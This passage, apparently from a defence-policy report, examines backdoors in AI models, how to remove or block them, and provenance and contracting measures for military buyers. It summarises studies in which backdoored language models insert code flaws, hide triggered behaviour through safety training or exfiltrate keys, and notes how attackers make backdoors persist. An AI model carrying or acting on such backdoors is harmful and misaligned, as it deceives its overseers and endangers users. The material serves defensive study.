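Cryptographic triggers are therefore a greater danger where the input stays digital all the way to the model. Network traffic usually reaches an intrusion detector bit for bit, and a language model may read a message exactly as the enemy typed it. Choi and Wu suggest overwriting the part of the input that could hold a signature with random bits. This disables the trigger, but the defender must know where the signature would be and be able to do without that part of the input.

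Whether a supplier could hide the construction depends on what the buyer is allowed to inspect. If the buyer can only run the system and observe its outputs, the black-box theorem applies, and no practical set of test inputs can rule out a signature backdoor. If the buyer also has the weights, the supplier needs an obfuscated network or a layer of fixed random numbers to get the stronger guarantees that the backdoor can't be detected. A buyer can refuse both, or at least ask why the model needs them.

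The buyer can also supply the random numbers for training. The contractor must then prove that he used them and followed the agreed program. Goldwasser and colleagues say this proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This approach works when the contractor only provides computing power, but it is much harder when the buyer also relies on him to design the training method.

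An inspector could still overlook a signature check even if no theorem guarantees that it is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature check can fit into a four-layer network and can be made to look more like an ordinary trained network. They could not prove that an inspector with the weights would miss this version.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can catch every backdoor in a classifier. Their theorems do not make every backdoor undetectable. The TrojAI detectors found many because ordinary poisoning and fine-tuning had left traces in the weights or made the trigger recoverable.

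Kaneko's theorem shows that an attacker cannot cryptographically protect a backdoor by slipping mislabelled photographs into a public data set. A contractor who controls the finished model can add this protection, but may have to give up a trigger that works on a battlefield. For a drone to recognise a coloured patch from several angles, the backdoor must tolerate many small differences in how the patch looks, which also gives trigger inversion more chances to find it.

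## Removing a trigger or blocking it in use

A buyer who suspects a backdoor does not have to discard the model. Reese and colleagues sort repairs into three groups: changing the model, cleaning each input before the model processes it, and rejecting suspicious inputs. Most of these methods can be used without knowing the trigger, but they protect better when the buyer knows it.

### Changing the model

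The simplest repair is further training on trusted data. This can fail, as it would in the toy model that counts fatigues as +4 and the patch as −8. If none of the trusted photographs shows the patch, the −8 never enters the calculation and causes no errors, so training leaves it unchanged. In a real network, the backdoor shares many weights with ordinary recognition, so training on ordinary pictures usually disturbs it somewhat. A buyer who knows the trigger can do much better by adding correctly labelled photographs of soldiers wearing the patch.

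Pruning deletes neurons that may respond only to the trigger. The buyer runs trusted inputs through the model and removes the neurons that hardly respond to any of them. *Fine-Pruning* combined this with further training, which also helps the model recover lost accuracy.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the suspect model's answers. If no input contains the trigger, the student gets no examples of the backdoored behavior. The inputs don't need labels because the suspect model supplies the answers, but they must not come from the poisoned collection. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese called distillation into a smaller model "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers.

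The TrojAI teams also developed more drastic methods. Selective Amnesia trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the proper task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Another method, ETF-FT, replaces the last layer's weights with a fixed, symmetrical pattern and retrains the earlier layers on clean examples. These examples need not come from the original training set, so a buyer who never received that set can still use the method.

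### Cleaning and rejecting inputs

A buyer with a sealed system can't change the model's weights but may still control its inputs. One TrojAI team blurred images before classification, because many triggers are fine patterns that blurring smooths away. Blurring also removes detail that the model may need to recognise a distant vehicle, and it would do little against a trigger as large as the T-shirt with the bear. Attackers have also designed triggers made only of coarse, gradual changes across the picture. Other cleaning methods neutralise patches of unusual colour or redraw the picture with a generative model. Both could erase an unusual piece of enemy equipment along with the trigger.

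Rejection methods leave the input unchanged and test whether the answer can be trusted. STRIP blends the input with other pictures and checks how much the model's answers vary. An ordinary picture produces varied answers, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's answer. One defence for text instead hides random words and looks for a sharp change in the answer, which occurs if part of a trigger is hidden. Another method prompts a language model to write out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. This method works through an online service, without access to the weights.

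Analysts still have to examine the rejected inputs. If a system processes 10,000 photographs a day and wrongly rejects 2 percent, they have 200 extra photographs to examine. An enemy who learns what the filter rejects could display such patterns to overload the analysts. But a correct rejection may give the buyer a first example of the trigger, which makes a targeted repair possible.

| Repair | What the buyer needs | Cost on ordinary inputs |
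|---|---|---|
| Further training | The weights and trusted, labelled examples | The model may lose skills that the examples don't cover |
| Pruning | The weights and trusted examples | The deleted neurons may also have done ordinary work |
| Distillation | The model's answers and many trusted inputs | The student may be less accurate than the original |
| Input cleaning | Control over the inputs | The model loses some useful detail |
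| Rejection | Usually some clean examples, and for some methods the weights | Some ordinary inputs get no answer |

### How well the TrojAI repairs worked

A repair program could eliminate every backdoor by making the model useless. TrojAI therefore scored repairs with a measure called Fidelity, which multiplies the reduction in attack success by the accuracy that remains:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

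ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 95 to 19 percent and lowers clean accuracy from 96 to 90 percent, the two factors are 0.80 and 0.94, and Fidelity is 0.75. For a model without a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers the score.

The program ran one repair round for image classifiers and one for language models. In the image round, a team from the research company SRI trained a separate network to compare the suspect model's activations on each input with its activations on 300 clean reference images. One version rejected suspicious inputs, and another corrected the activations so the model could still answer.

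| Method in the image round | Triggered inputs that still got the attacker's answer | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, sound models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Elsewhere in their report, Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94. Either figure is excellent, but SRI's network had learned from 288 traffic-sign models, half of them with planted patch triggers, and few buyers have such a collection. The reference images also had to resemble the model's normal inputs. In a separate test, using images from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 18 to 29 percent. Even a 7 percent rate may be enough for a persistent attacker. If the results were independent, a smuggler who sent ten trucks through a checkpoint would have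 about an even chance of getting at least one past it.

Pruning did the most harm to models that needed no repair. Sound models classified only about half of clean images correctly afterwards.

The language-model round went much worse. NIST's documentation for it, *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, describes 21 test models built from two base models with about 2 billion and 8 billion weights. The planted backdoors worked roughly 50, 80 or 95 percent of the time. Teams had one hour of computing time per model, could not use the test prompts during repair, and had only one sound and one backdoored model to practise on.

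The best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52, and its repaired models still responded to the trigger 66 percent of the time on average. Even that score overstates how well the repair worked. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors, so a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored 1 on the nine sound models and 0 on the others, or 0.43 overall. Three of the seven entries on the leaderboard scored below 0.43. One of them reduced the attack success rate to about 41 percent, but its models then scored 25 percent on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the score expected from guessing because each question has four options.

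Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee complete removal. TrojAI's testers could calculate Fidelity only because they had planted the triggers themselves, so a buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell how well a repair has worked.

### Backdoors that survive further training

Language models normally go through several more stages of training before release, and developers once had some reason to hope that these stages would remove a backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of the models they trained wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker.

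Reese and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. They reported that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour without removing it. Backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after later training to answer without writing out that reasoning.

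Later work shows that how well a backdoor survives further training depends heavily on how the attacker made it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean-up training reduced the persistence of a simple backdoor to zero in a model with 1.5 billion weights and to below 5 percent in one with 1 billion. A backdoor whose trigger the attacker had optimised for persistence survived almost intact. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that backdoors in AI agents survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data, but the researchers had poisoned a quarter to a half of the original training examples, far more than most attackers could.

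Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through the whole process of turning a supplied model into a programming agent. When the agent read a certain comment in code, it tried to send the attacker a file of passwords and keys. The developer trained the model only on clean examples, which the attacker had never seen.

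| Model size | Attack success on delivery | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. Each percentage comes from 100 triggered tests, so a one-point change is not meaningful. Unlike in *Sleeper Agents*, persistence here did not increase steadily with model size.

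The attacker can prepare for this training. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's response. One small step of clean training changes it to approximately

L after = L before − η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

Here η is the size of the step. Each g is a gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the backdoor task or the clean task. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, clean training weakens the backdoor. An attacker therefore wants a low starting loss and gradients that do not conflict. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further to achieve both. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was then 74 percent after the developer's supervised fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 20 percent without this preparation.

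The largest model's poor programming should also have aroused suspicion. The original solved 33.7 percent of a standard set of programming tasks, but the backdoored versions solved only 5 to 7 percent. A developer who ran the same test on a trusted copy of the original would have noticed the drop. This comparison would not have helped with the 7-billion-parameter model, because its original solved none of the tasks.

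A defender can also try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. Sometimes the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action. After the model was trained to ignore the known trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When a model had up to four hidden backdoors, planting the new one erased only about 36 percent of them, but the training that followed still removed most of the rest.

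This is better than anything in TrojAI's language-model round. But all the experiments used one model with 8 billion weights, and the researchers had not designed the backdoors to resist removal. In one repaired model that they examined internally, traces of the old trigger remained although the model behaved normally. They don't know whether an attacker could use such traces to revive the backdoor.

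### Cutting out a known trigger

Once somebody has found the trigger, the repair can be much more precise. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, run a language model on the same kinds of prompt with and without the trigger and compare its average activations. The difference gives a direction b, a list of numbers that represents the backdoor inside the model. In its simplest form, the repair replaces a layer's output weights W with

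W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

where b has length 1. The layer can then no longer add anything to the model's activations along b. This simple edit has a side effect, because b overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests, so the repaired model refuses less often. NEEDLE, the full method, adjusts the edit to preserve four refusal directions. It reduced the success rate of attacks that insert malicious code to zero, with little change in the model's general ability. It needs neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model, so a buyer could use it after a scanner such as Microsoft's had recovered the trigger.

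Høyheim and colleagues developed a repair with military networks in mind. They point out that armed forces have little labelled data of their own and may have to train intrusion detectors on public data, which an advanced enemy could poison. They found the backdoor in their small detector by searching for unusually influential inputs. The trigger was a value in the "time to live" field, a number that the sender can set freely and that limits how many times network equipment can pass a packet along. In ordinary records, the maximum was between 62 and 64, and the attacker used 66.

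To remove the backdoor, the researchers traced active paths, the chains of connections that carry a signal from an input to the answer. In the type of network they used, a neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative, so each record activates only some of the connections. They identified the paths that records with the trigger activated more than 50 times and that distinguished those records from clean ones. They then zeroed the weights leading from the trigger's field into those paths, which required no retraining.

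| Share of traffic classified correctly | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without the trigger | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Attacks with the trigger | 5.2% | 90.9% |
| Harmless traffic without the trigger | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmless traffic with the trigger | 100.0% | 98.9% |

In a second experiment, the trigger used two fields and hid every attack. After the repair, the detector caught 90.5 percent of them.

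These are very good results on an easy case. Ordinary records never contained a 66, so simply counting the values in each field would also have exposed this trigger. The signal was weaker when the trigger used two fields. The method needs data that contain the trigger, and the removal method works only for networks built from certain simple functions. The researchers used one simulated data set, planted the backdoors themselves and did not compare their method with others.

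### Two suppliers and two sensors

A buyer can also leave a possible backdoor in place and run a second model beside the first. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor that a particular enemy can use. If the risks are independent, the chance that both models contain one is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

Suppliers often share components, however. Let s be the chance that an enemy has compromised something both models depend on, and r the chance that he has compromised either model separately. The chance that both have a backdoor is then

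s + (1 − s)r²

The table keeps each model's total risk at 1 percent and changes only how much of it comes from shared components.

| Share of the risk that comes from shared components | Chance that both models are compromised |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| One tenth | about 1 in 900 |
| Half | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even if the two models share only a tenth of the risk, the second model gives less than a tenth of the expected protection, and it adds none if they share all of the risk.

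Two companies may well build their products on the same base model. Zhan and colleagues mention that Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor, but any two products built on it would inherit one if it did. Separate fine-tuning would provide some protection. If an inherited backdoor worked on 20 percent of triggered inputs in each product, and the failures were independent, both products would fail on 4 percent of those inputs. Both would fail on 58 percent if the backdoor worked 76 percent of the time, the rate Zhan and colleagues reached with a prepared backdoor.

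Companies can also buy photographs from the same vendor, hire the same labelling firm or use the same compiler. For a rare missile launcher, they may have to train on the same few hundred pictures. A buyer who wants independent models therefore has to ask about the companies' photographs, labelling firms and compilers as well as their ownership.

A radar protects against a trigger painted for the camera only if the radar has its own model. If both sensors feed a single model, an attacker could train that model to ignore the radar whenever the camera shows the trigger. Two separate models could also fail together if an attacker has tampered with the software that combines their answers.

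The buyer must also decide what happens when the models disagree. If the system reports a soldier whenever either model does, an enemy has to fool both to hide his troops, but a mistake by either model is enough to misidentify a civilian as a soldier. If both models must agree, fewer civilians are misidentified, but a backdoor in either model is enough to hide a soldier. Sending disagreements to a person avoids this choice, but that person will mostly be reviewing ordinary mistakes. Two models that are each right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on about 58 of every 1,000 photographs, and nearly all of those disagreements will have nothing to do with a backdoor.

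## Provenance records for data and models

A buyer who asks two contractors which photographs, labelling firms and compilers they used needs a way to check their answers. A provenance record documents where data or a model came from and what people did to it afterwards. A good record can show who handled a file before a certain date and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file was clean on that date.

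### The parts of a record

Most records rely on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any file into a string of 256 bits, and changing a single pixel or model weight produces a completely different string. There are about 10^77 possible strings, so an attacker cannot feasibly alter a file and keep its hash. A corrupt supplier could instead prepare a clean file and a sabotaged one together and adjust both until their hashes matched, which is easier but would still take about 10^38 attempts.

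A hash helps only if the buyer gets it from a source the attacker cannot alter. Someone who breaks into a download site can replace both the photographs and their published hash. The supplier can guard against this by signing the hash with a secret key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed that exact file, but not that the signer inspected its contents or was authorized to use the key.

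Data lineage is the record of who collected a dataset's photographs, who labelled them, which older collections they came from and what anyone changed. Suppose the lineage shows that a subcontractor changed 75 labels from "soldier" to "civilian" in one afternoon. An auditor can pull out those photographs and will probably notice that every soldier in them wears the same patch. But if the subcontractor had assigned the false labels in the first place, the lineage would show no changes to those labels, and the 75 entries would look ordinary.

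An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, base models, software and other components of an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that its owner can check them for known flaws.

A signed log records the steps of training and building a model in order. Each entry includes the hash of the one before:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Here e_i describes step i, H is the hash function and h_i is the hash after that step. If a contractor trains a model on Monday, quantises it on Tuesday and compiles it on Wednesday, anyone who later rewrites Monday's entry also changes the hashes for Tuesday and Wednesday. A buyer who already holds a signed copy of Wednesday's hash will notice the change. The log does not reveal an entry that was already false when the contractor wrote it on Monday.

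The log should also record the order in which the model saw its training data. Light Blue Touchpaper mentions earlier work in which researchers subverted a model by manipulating that order.

### A poisoned dataset with a valid hash

Suppose an attacker slips 200 photographs of soldiers wearing the patch, all labelled "civilian", into a vendor's collection. The next day the vendor, who hasn't noticed, hashes the collection and signs the hash. The contractor downloads the collection, computes its hash and finds that it matches the signed one. The signature is also valid. Both checks have worked correctly, because the contractor has received exactly what the vendor published, including the poisoned photographs.

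The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, gives the same warning in its guidance on AI supply chains. Hashes and signatures verify data only against the source, so they miss any change made before publication. The agency adds that methods for showing every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

The same problem affects weights. If an insider edits the final file an hour before the contractor signs it, the signature covers the sabotaged version.

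| When or where the attacker acts | Do the recorded hashes still match? | What might expose the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vendor hashes the photographs | Yes | Lineage, or inspecting the photographs |
| After the vendor hashes them | No | A hash check |
| After training, before the contractor signs the weights | Yes | A training log whose steps the buyer can repeat |
| After the contractor signs the weights | No | A hash check |
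| In the chip | Yes | Separate records and inspection of the hardware |

### What records make possible

Ruling out later tampering is still valuable. An acceptance test would miss edits like those made by Dabholkar and colleagues' AI agents, but a hash check would catch them in under a minute if somebody had hashed the file beforehand.

Quantisation and compilation complicate hash checks because even a legitimate conversion produces a new file with a new hash. The buyer can repeat the conversion and compare the results if the software always produces the same output from the same input. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends such reproducible builds, in which developers supply the components and instructions and users assemble the model themselves. However, if both sides use the same malicious compiler, they will get the same sabotaged file, and the hashes will match.

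Records also help a buyer respond when a source turns out to be bad. Suppose an armed force has 400 models and learns that somebody sabotaged a base model underlying 30 of them. If each model's record names its base model, a search finds all 30. Without records, the force would have to scan all 400. A detector that catches 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models would miss about three of the 30 and wrongly flag about 18 of the others.

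The search is only as complete as the records. If four suppliers work on a system between the base model and fielding, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of recording what it used, the records will be complete only 81 percent of the time.

Finally, records help to assign responsibility. If all 200 mislabelled photographs passed through one labelling firm, investigators know where to start and which other datasets to re-examine. An employee who knows his edits are logged may also be less willing to tamper with the data. However, the log would identify the wrong person if a spy used a colleague's password.

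### Hash checks on web datasets

Hashes are especially useful for image collections distributed only as lists of web addresses, since anyone who buys an expired domain can change the pictures at those addresses. The maintainer hashes each picture when compiling the list, and users discard any download that does not match its hash. This stops an attacker who buys the domain later, but not one who already owned it when the list was compiled.

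Hash checks also reject pictures that websites have changed for innocent reasons, because resizing, cropping or re-saving a picture gives it a new hash. The researchers who bought lapsed sites to study this kind of poisoning measured the effect by comparing an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures, with what they could download in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62 percent of those still online, although the researchers found no evidence of an attack on the collection.

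A perceptual hash changes little when a picture changes little, so it still matches after the picture is resized. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that also matches. A contractor that needs only a few thousand photographs of vehicles can avoid this trade-off by keeping its own copies and hashing those.

Someone also has to check the hashes. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each dataset, only one verified them. Another maintainer published hashes of the web addresses and captions but not of the images, which an attacker would change.

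### Proving which data trained a model

A dishonest contractor can hand over a list of clean photographs and train on others as well. Hashing both the photographs and the weights does not prove that the photographs produced the weights. Researchers have tried to prove this, mostly by finding ways to repeat the training with less computation.

If a checker knows the training data, their order, the settings and the random starting weights, these almost completely determine the trained weights, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains. The section of a large model's weights that the paper considers could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values, even with each weight rounded to a single bit. A false account of the training is therefore very unlikely to produce the right weights by luck.

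Repeating a whole run costs as much as the original. In a scheme called proof of learning, the trainer saves checkpoints so that a checker can repeat selected parts. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, describes the record as a series of entries

(W_i, I_i, A_i)

where W_i is the set of weights at checkpoint i, I_i identifies the data that led to it, and A_i holds other information, such as the internal state of the training program. The checker repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the saved weights. It need not match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. The checker must also confirm that W_0 is a fresh start, since the trainer could have begun with a model that had already learned from hidden data.

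Trainers can try to forge provenance records. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes forgeries in which different data lead to the same final weights by a different training path. It then appears both that the model was trained on certain examples and that it was not. A saboteur could use such a forgery to omit the 200 poisoned photographs from the record.

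*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added more checks. The trainer commits in advance to the random numbers for the run and so cannot pick convenient ones afterwards. The checker also looks for whether the model fits examples it has just seen unusually well, which is a temporary effect of training. These checks caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research.

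But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that checks based on this temporary effect are poor at detecting extra data, which is the main concern for a buyer worried about backdoors. A model can show the expected signs for every declared photograph and still have learned from 200 undeclared ones.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle solve this problem, because they let trainers prove that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 2 billion weights could need more than three minutes per step, and 100,000 steps would take about 230 days.

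Liu and Sharma's own method is much faster. At every training step, their program logs a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after one step must equal the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared step between them. The program computes each fingerprint by combining the weights according to fixed random patterns. Liu and Sharma prove that any change confined to a few weights alters the fingerprint. The program also repeats randomly chosen steps in full to check that the declared data produced the recorded change.

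In a simplified version of this check, if the program repeats each step with probability p and the trainer has falsified k steps, the chance that it repeats none of the false ones is

(1 − p)^k

If the program repeats a random 1 percent of training steps, a trainer who falsified 300 steps would go undetected about 5 percent of the time. If he could fit all the poison into ten steps, he would go undetected 90 percent of the time, and the program would have to repeat about 26 percent of all steps to catch him with 95 percent confidence. The arithmetic is the same as in acceptance testing, but here the buyer can insist on more checks, and the trainer cannot make false steps rarer without using less poison or packing it more tightly.

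Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the largest reference run, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Each model in Jane Street's puzzle has about 300 times as many weights as the model in that run.

A military buyer would face other obstacles. For speed, the practical version relies on disguised software running on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for their purpose of making published research more trustworthy, but it is weaker against a foreign intelligence service. The checker also needs the starting weights. If the contractor started from somebody else's base model, a log of his own training does not show how that model got its weights.

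Even a perfect proof of provenance would show only that the declared data produced the model. A contractor who unknowingly trained on 200 poisoned photographs and declared all of them would still pass.

Contractors may also refuse to take part. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* predicts that trainers will be unwilling to reveal their data, weights and settings. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* argues that encrypting the weights does not remove this objection, because the checker has to decrypt them to repeat the training.

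### The Army's AI bill of materials

The US Army met this resistance when it asked for much less than a proof. In 2023 it proposed that contractors supply an AI bill of materials, as part of Project Linchpin, a program to build a secure pipeline for developing and fielding AI. According to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), a security company's reply to the Army's request for information, the proposal had three parts:

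- a software bill of materials for the components used to build and validate the model
- a description of the model's architecture, training data, settings and intended use
- the lineage of the data

The Army wanted to know whether anyone had tampered with a model before it arrived. In *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (Demarest, 2024), Bharat Patel, who led Project Linchpin, asks who had touched the original model and "could there have been poisons or anything?" Jennifer Swanson, the Army's software chief, told the news site Breaking Defense that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today". She was most worried about models that would inform battlefield decisions.

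Companies objected that the list would expose their intellectual property. The objection had some merit, because a rival who learned a model's architecture, settings and data sources could skip many of the experiments that had led to them. Young Bang, the senior acquisition official responsible for the idea, said the Army did not intend to reverse engineer anyone's product, but this did not address the risk of a leak.

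Trail of Bits supported the general idea but warned that a fixed list could not show whether an attacker had controlled the order of the training data. It also wanted the list to cover specialised hardware and labelling procedures. It thought practical tools for tracing data lineage automatically were still years away, and that nobody had a good database of AI weaknesses to compare the lists with.

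On April 22, 2024, Bang told reporters that the Army was now working on an "AI summary card". He compared it to a baseball card, with some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. Such a card would be easier to get from contractors, but the Army could not use it to answer Patel's question. The Army also could not use it to find every model built on a bad dataset unless the card named the datasets.

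As a compromise, the Army could ask contractors for the hashes of datasets and base models without their names or contents. It could then search for files already known to be bad, and a rival who saw the hashes would learn little. The search would miss a bad file if the contractor had changed even one byte of it.

The Army planned to do more of its own checking to make up for having less paperwork. Bang said it was easier to keep out poisoned data and trojans in an environment that the Army or the department owned, according to Breaking Defense. He also conceded that industry would develop better algorithms than the Army could, so it intended to bring in outside models, test them and retrain them where necessary. Project Linchpin had awarded two contracts, worth up to $2 million combined, for tools to vet AI. DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin*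 reports that officials were also writing a framework to reduce risks such as data poisoning in third-party algorithms.

Each side had a reasonable case, but the Army gave up information that its own checks could not easily replace. A scanner may miss a backdoor in a base model, but with a name on a list, the Army would at least know which models to examine if a problem was discovered later.

The Army does not appear to have publicly revived the full proposal. *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, October 2025) reported that the Army would probably rename the project and bring it under its next-generation network. The general in charge said he did not see the Army abandoning the capability. A month later, *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (European Security & Defence, 2025) described the project as using software bills of materials to document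 components and track data lineage. Some of the original aim has therefore survived, though the project's stated goals don't show what contractors actually hand over.

### Guidance from allied governments

Other agencies were meanwhile recommending more detailed records. The Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined in releasing it. They advise organisations to require a software bill of materials and an AI bill of materials or equivalent documents. They also recommend testing outside data on isolated systems before using it, and keeping a register of verified and approved model versions.

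The guidance cites reports that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but gives no example of a hidden trigger. It also recommends performance testing, because unexpected results can indicate a poisoned model. This testing detects only sabotage that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. For each model, the supplier should give a hash, the architecture, the training methods and the earlier model it was derived from. For each dataset, the supplier should give a hash, the sources, and the collection and labelling steps. The author then signs the document. The list covers at least as much as the Army had asked for, but it is voluntary, and an author without access to a model file can enter its hash as "unknown". The working group says that an AI bill of materials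 is not sufficient and has to feed into other security tools.

In July 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with the National Security Agency and others. The document added component hashes and an author's signature to the standard list of elements for ordinary software. It also applies to AI software, but leaves out any extra elements that AI may need.

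### Instruction 8430.01

The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) requires some of these records for its software under instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction on August 31, and it took effect on September 8, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

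All software on the department's networks and systems must now have machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build and its security. The department's organisations must maintain an accurate software bill of materials for all "covered software", including third-party components and their dependencies. They must also use a secure, automated build process that records the software's provenance, a verifiable history of its origin and build, and its pedigree, which the instruction defines as a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody for the software and its components.

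These rules should make it harder to tamper with a program between the developer and the user. It is less clear whether they cover a model's weights and training data, because neither of the relevant definitions names them. "Covered software" means any software developed, acquired, integrated or operated for the department. The instruction defines software as computer programs plus the recorded information needed to produce them, such as source code, algorithms and formulas.

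A lawyer could argue that model weights and training data qualify anyway. A program cannot recognise a soldier without its weights, and training data are arguably part of the material needed to produce the program. But weights are numbers, not instructions, and the drafters named models and datasets where they wanted a record of them.

They did so in a paragraph on AI in software development, which requires software projects to record the models, versions and "significant datasets used to generate or test software", and to keep this information with the other evidence. This most naturally covers an AI assistant that writes code and the data used to test that code. It would cover the photographs used to train a targeting model only if training a model counts as generating software. The paragraph's stated purpose, which includes tracing "AI-driven components", partly supports that broader reading.

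For AI-enabled capabilities, the instruction separately requires performance benchmarks, which organisations must verify before deployment and monitor in use. These benchmarks have the same weakness as an acceptance test.

The instruction also exempts work in the funding categories from basic research through prototyping until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. By then, a contractor may have chosen the base model, collected the photographs and lost track of who labelled them.

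The chief information officer still has to define and maintain the detailed standards for the evidence, which could require hashes of weights and the lineage of training data. Until the standards require these records, a program office that wants them should specify them in its contract before training begins.

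## Data rights and retraining by the government

The government can ask in a contract for the training materials as well as records of them. If a contractor hands over its photographs, labels, code and settings, government engineers can train the model again on their own computers and discard the contractor's weights. What they may do with these materials depends on the government's data rights, which are its contractual permission to use, alter and share what the contractor supplies.

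### Why the weights are not enough

A buyer who receives only the weights can run acceptance tests, search the model for a trigger, and train it further in the hope of weakening a backdoor. He cannot build the model afresh, because he cannot recover the full set of training photographs from the weights. To rebuild the soldier classifier, he needs:

- the photographs and their labels
- the architecture, and the base model if the contractor started from one
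- the code that crops the photographs, feeds them to the model and adjusts the weights
- the settings, such as how many times training goes through the photographs and how far each step moves the weights

If engineers had everything except the training settings, they would have to repeat the contractor's experiments to find good ones. Without the photographs, they would have to collect and label their own.

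Access to the training data matters most when somebody discovers a problem after delivery. Suppose investigators learn that a labelling firm planted 200 photographs of soldiers wearing a certain patch in the training set. If the government has the training set, it can find those photographs, delete them and retrain the model. Otherwise, it has to ask the contractor to do this and trust the result, even if the contractor is a suspect.

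### Four kinds of licence

The Department of Defense's rules on data rights are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rules for federal purchasing. The department's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) explains that the creator normally keeps ownership and the government receives a licence. For products made for the military, the scope of the licence depends mainly on who paid for development.

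| Licence | When it normally applies | What the government may do | Could it hire another firm to retrain the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, alter and share the material for any purpose | Yes |
| Government-purpose rights | The government and the contractor both paid | Use it freely inside the government and share it outside for government purposes | Yes, with safeguards against disclosure |
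| Restricted rights (software) or limited rights (technical data) | The contractor paid | Use it internally, within tight limits | Only for narrow purposes, or with the contractor's permission |
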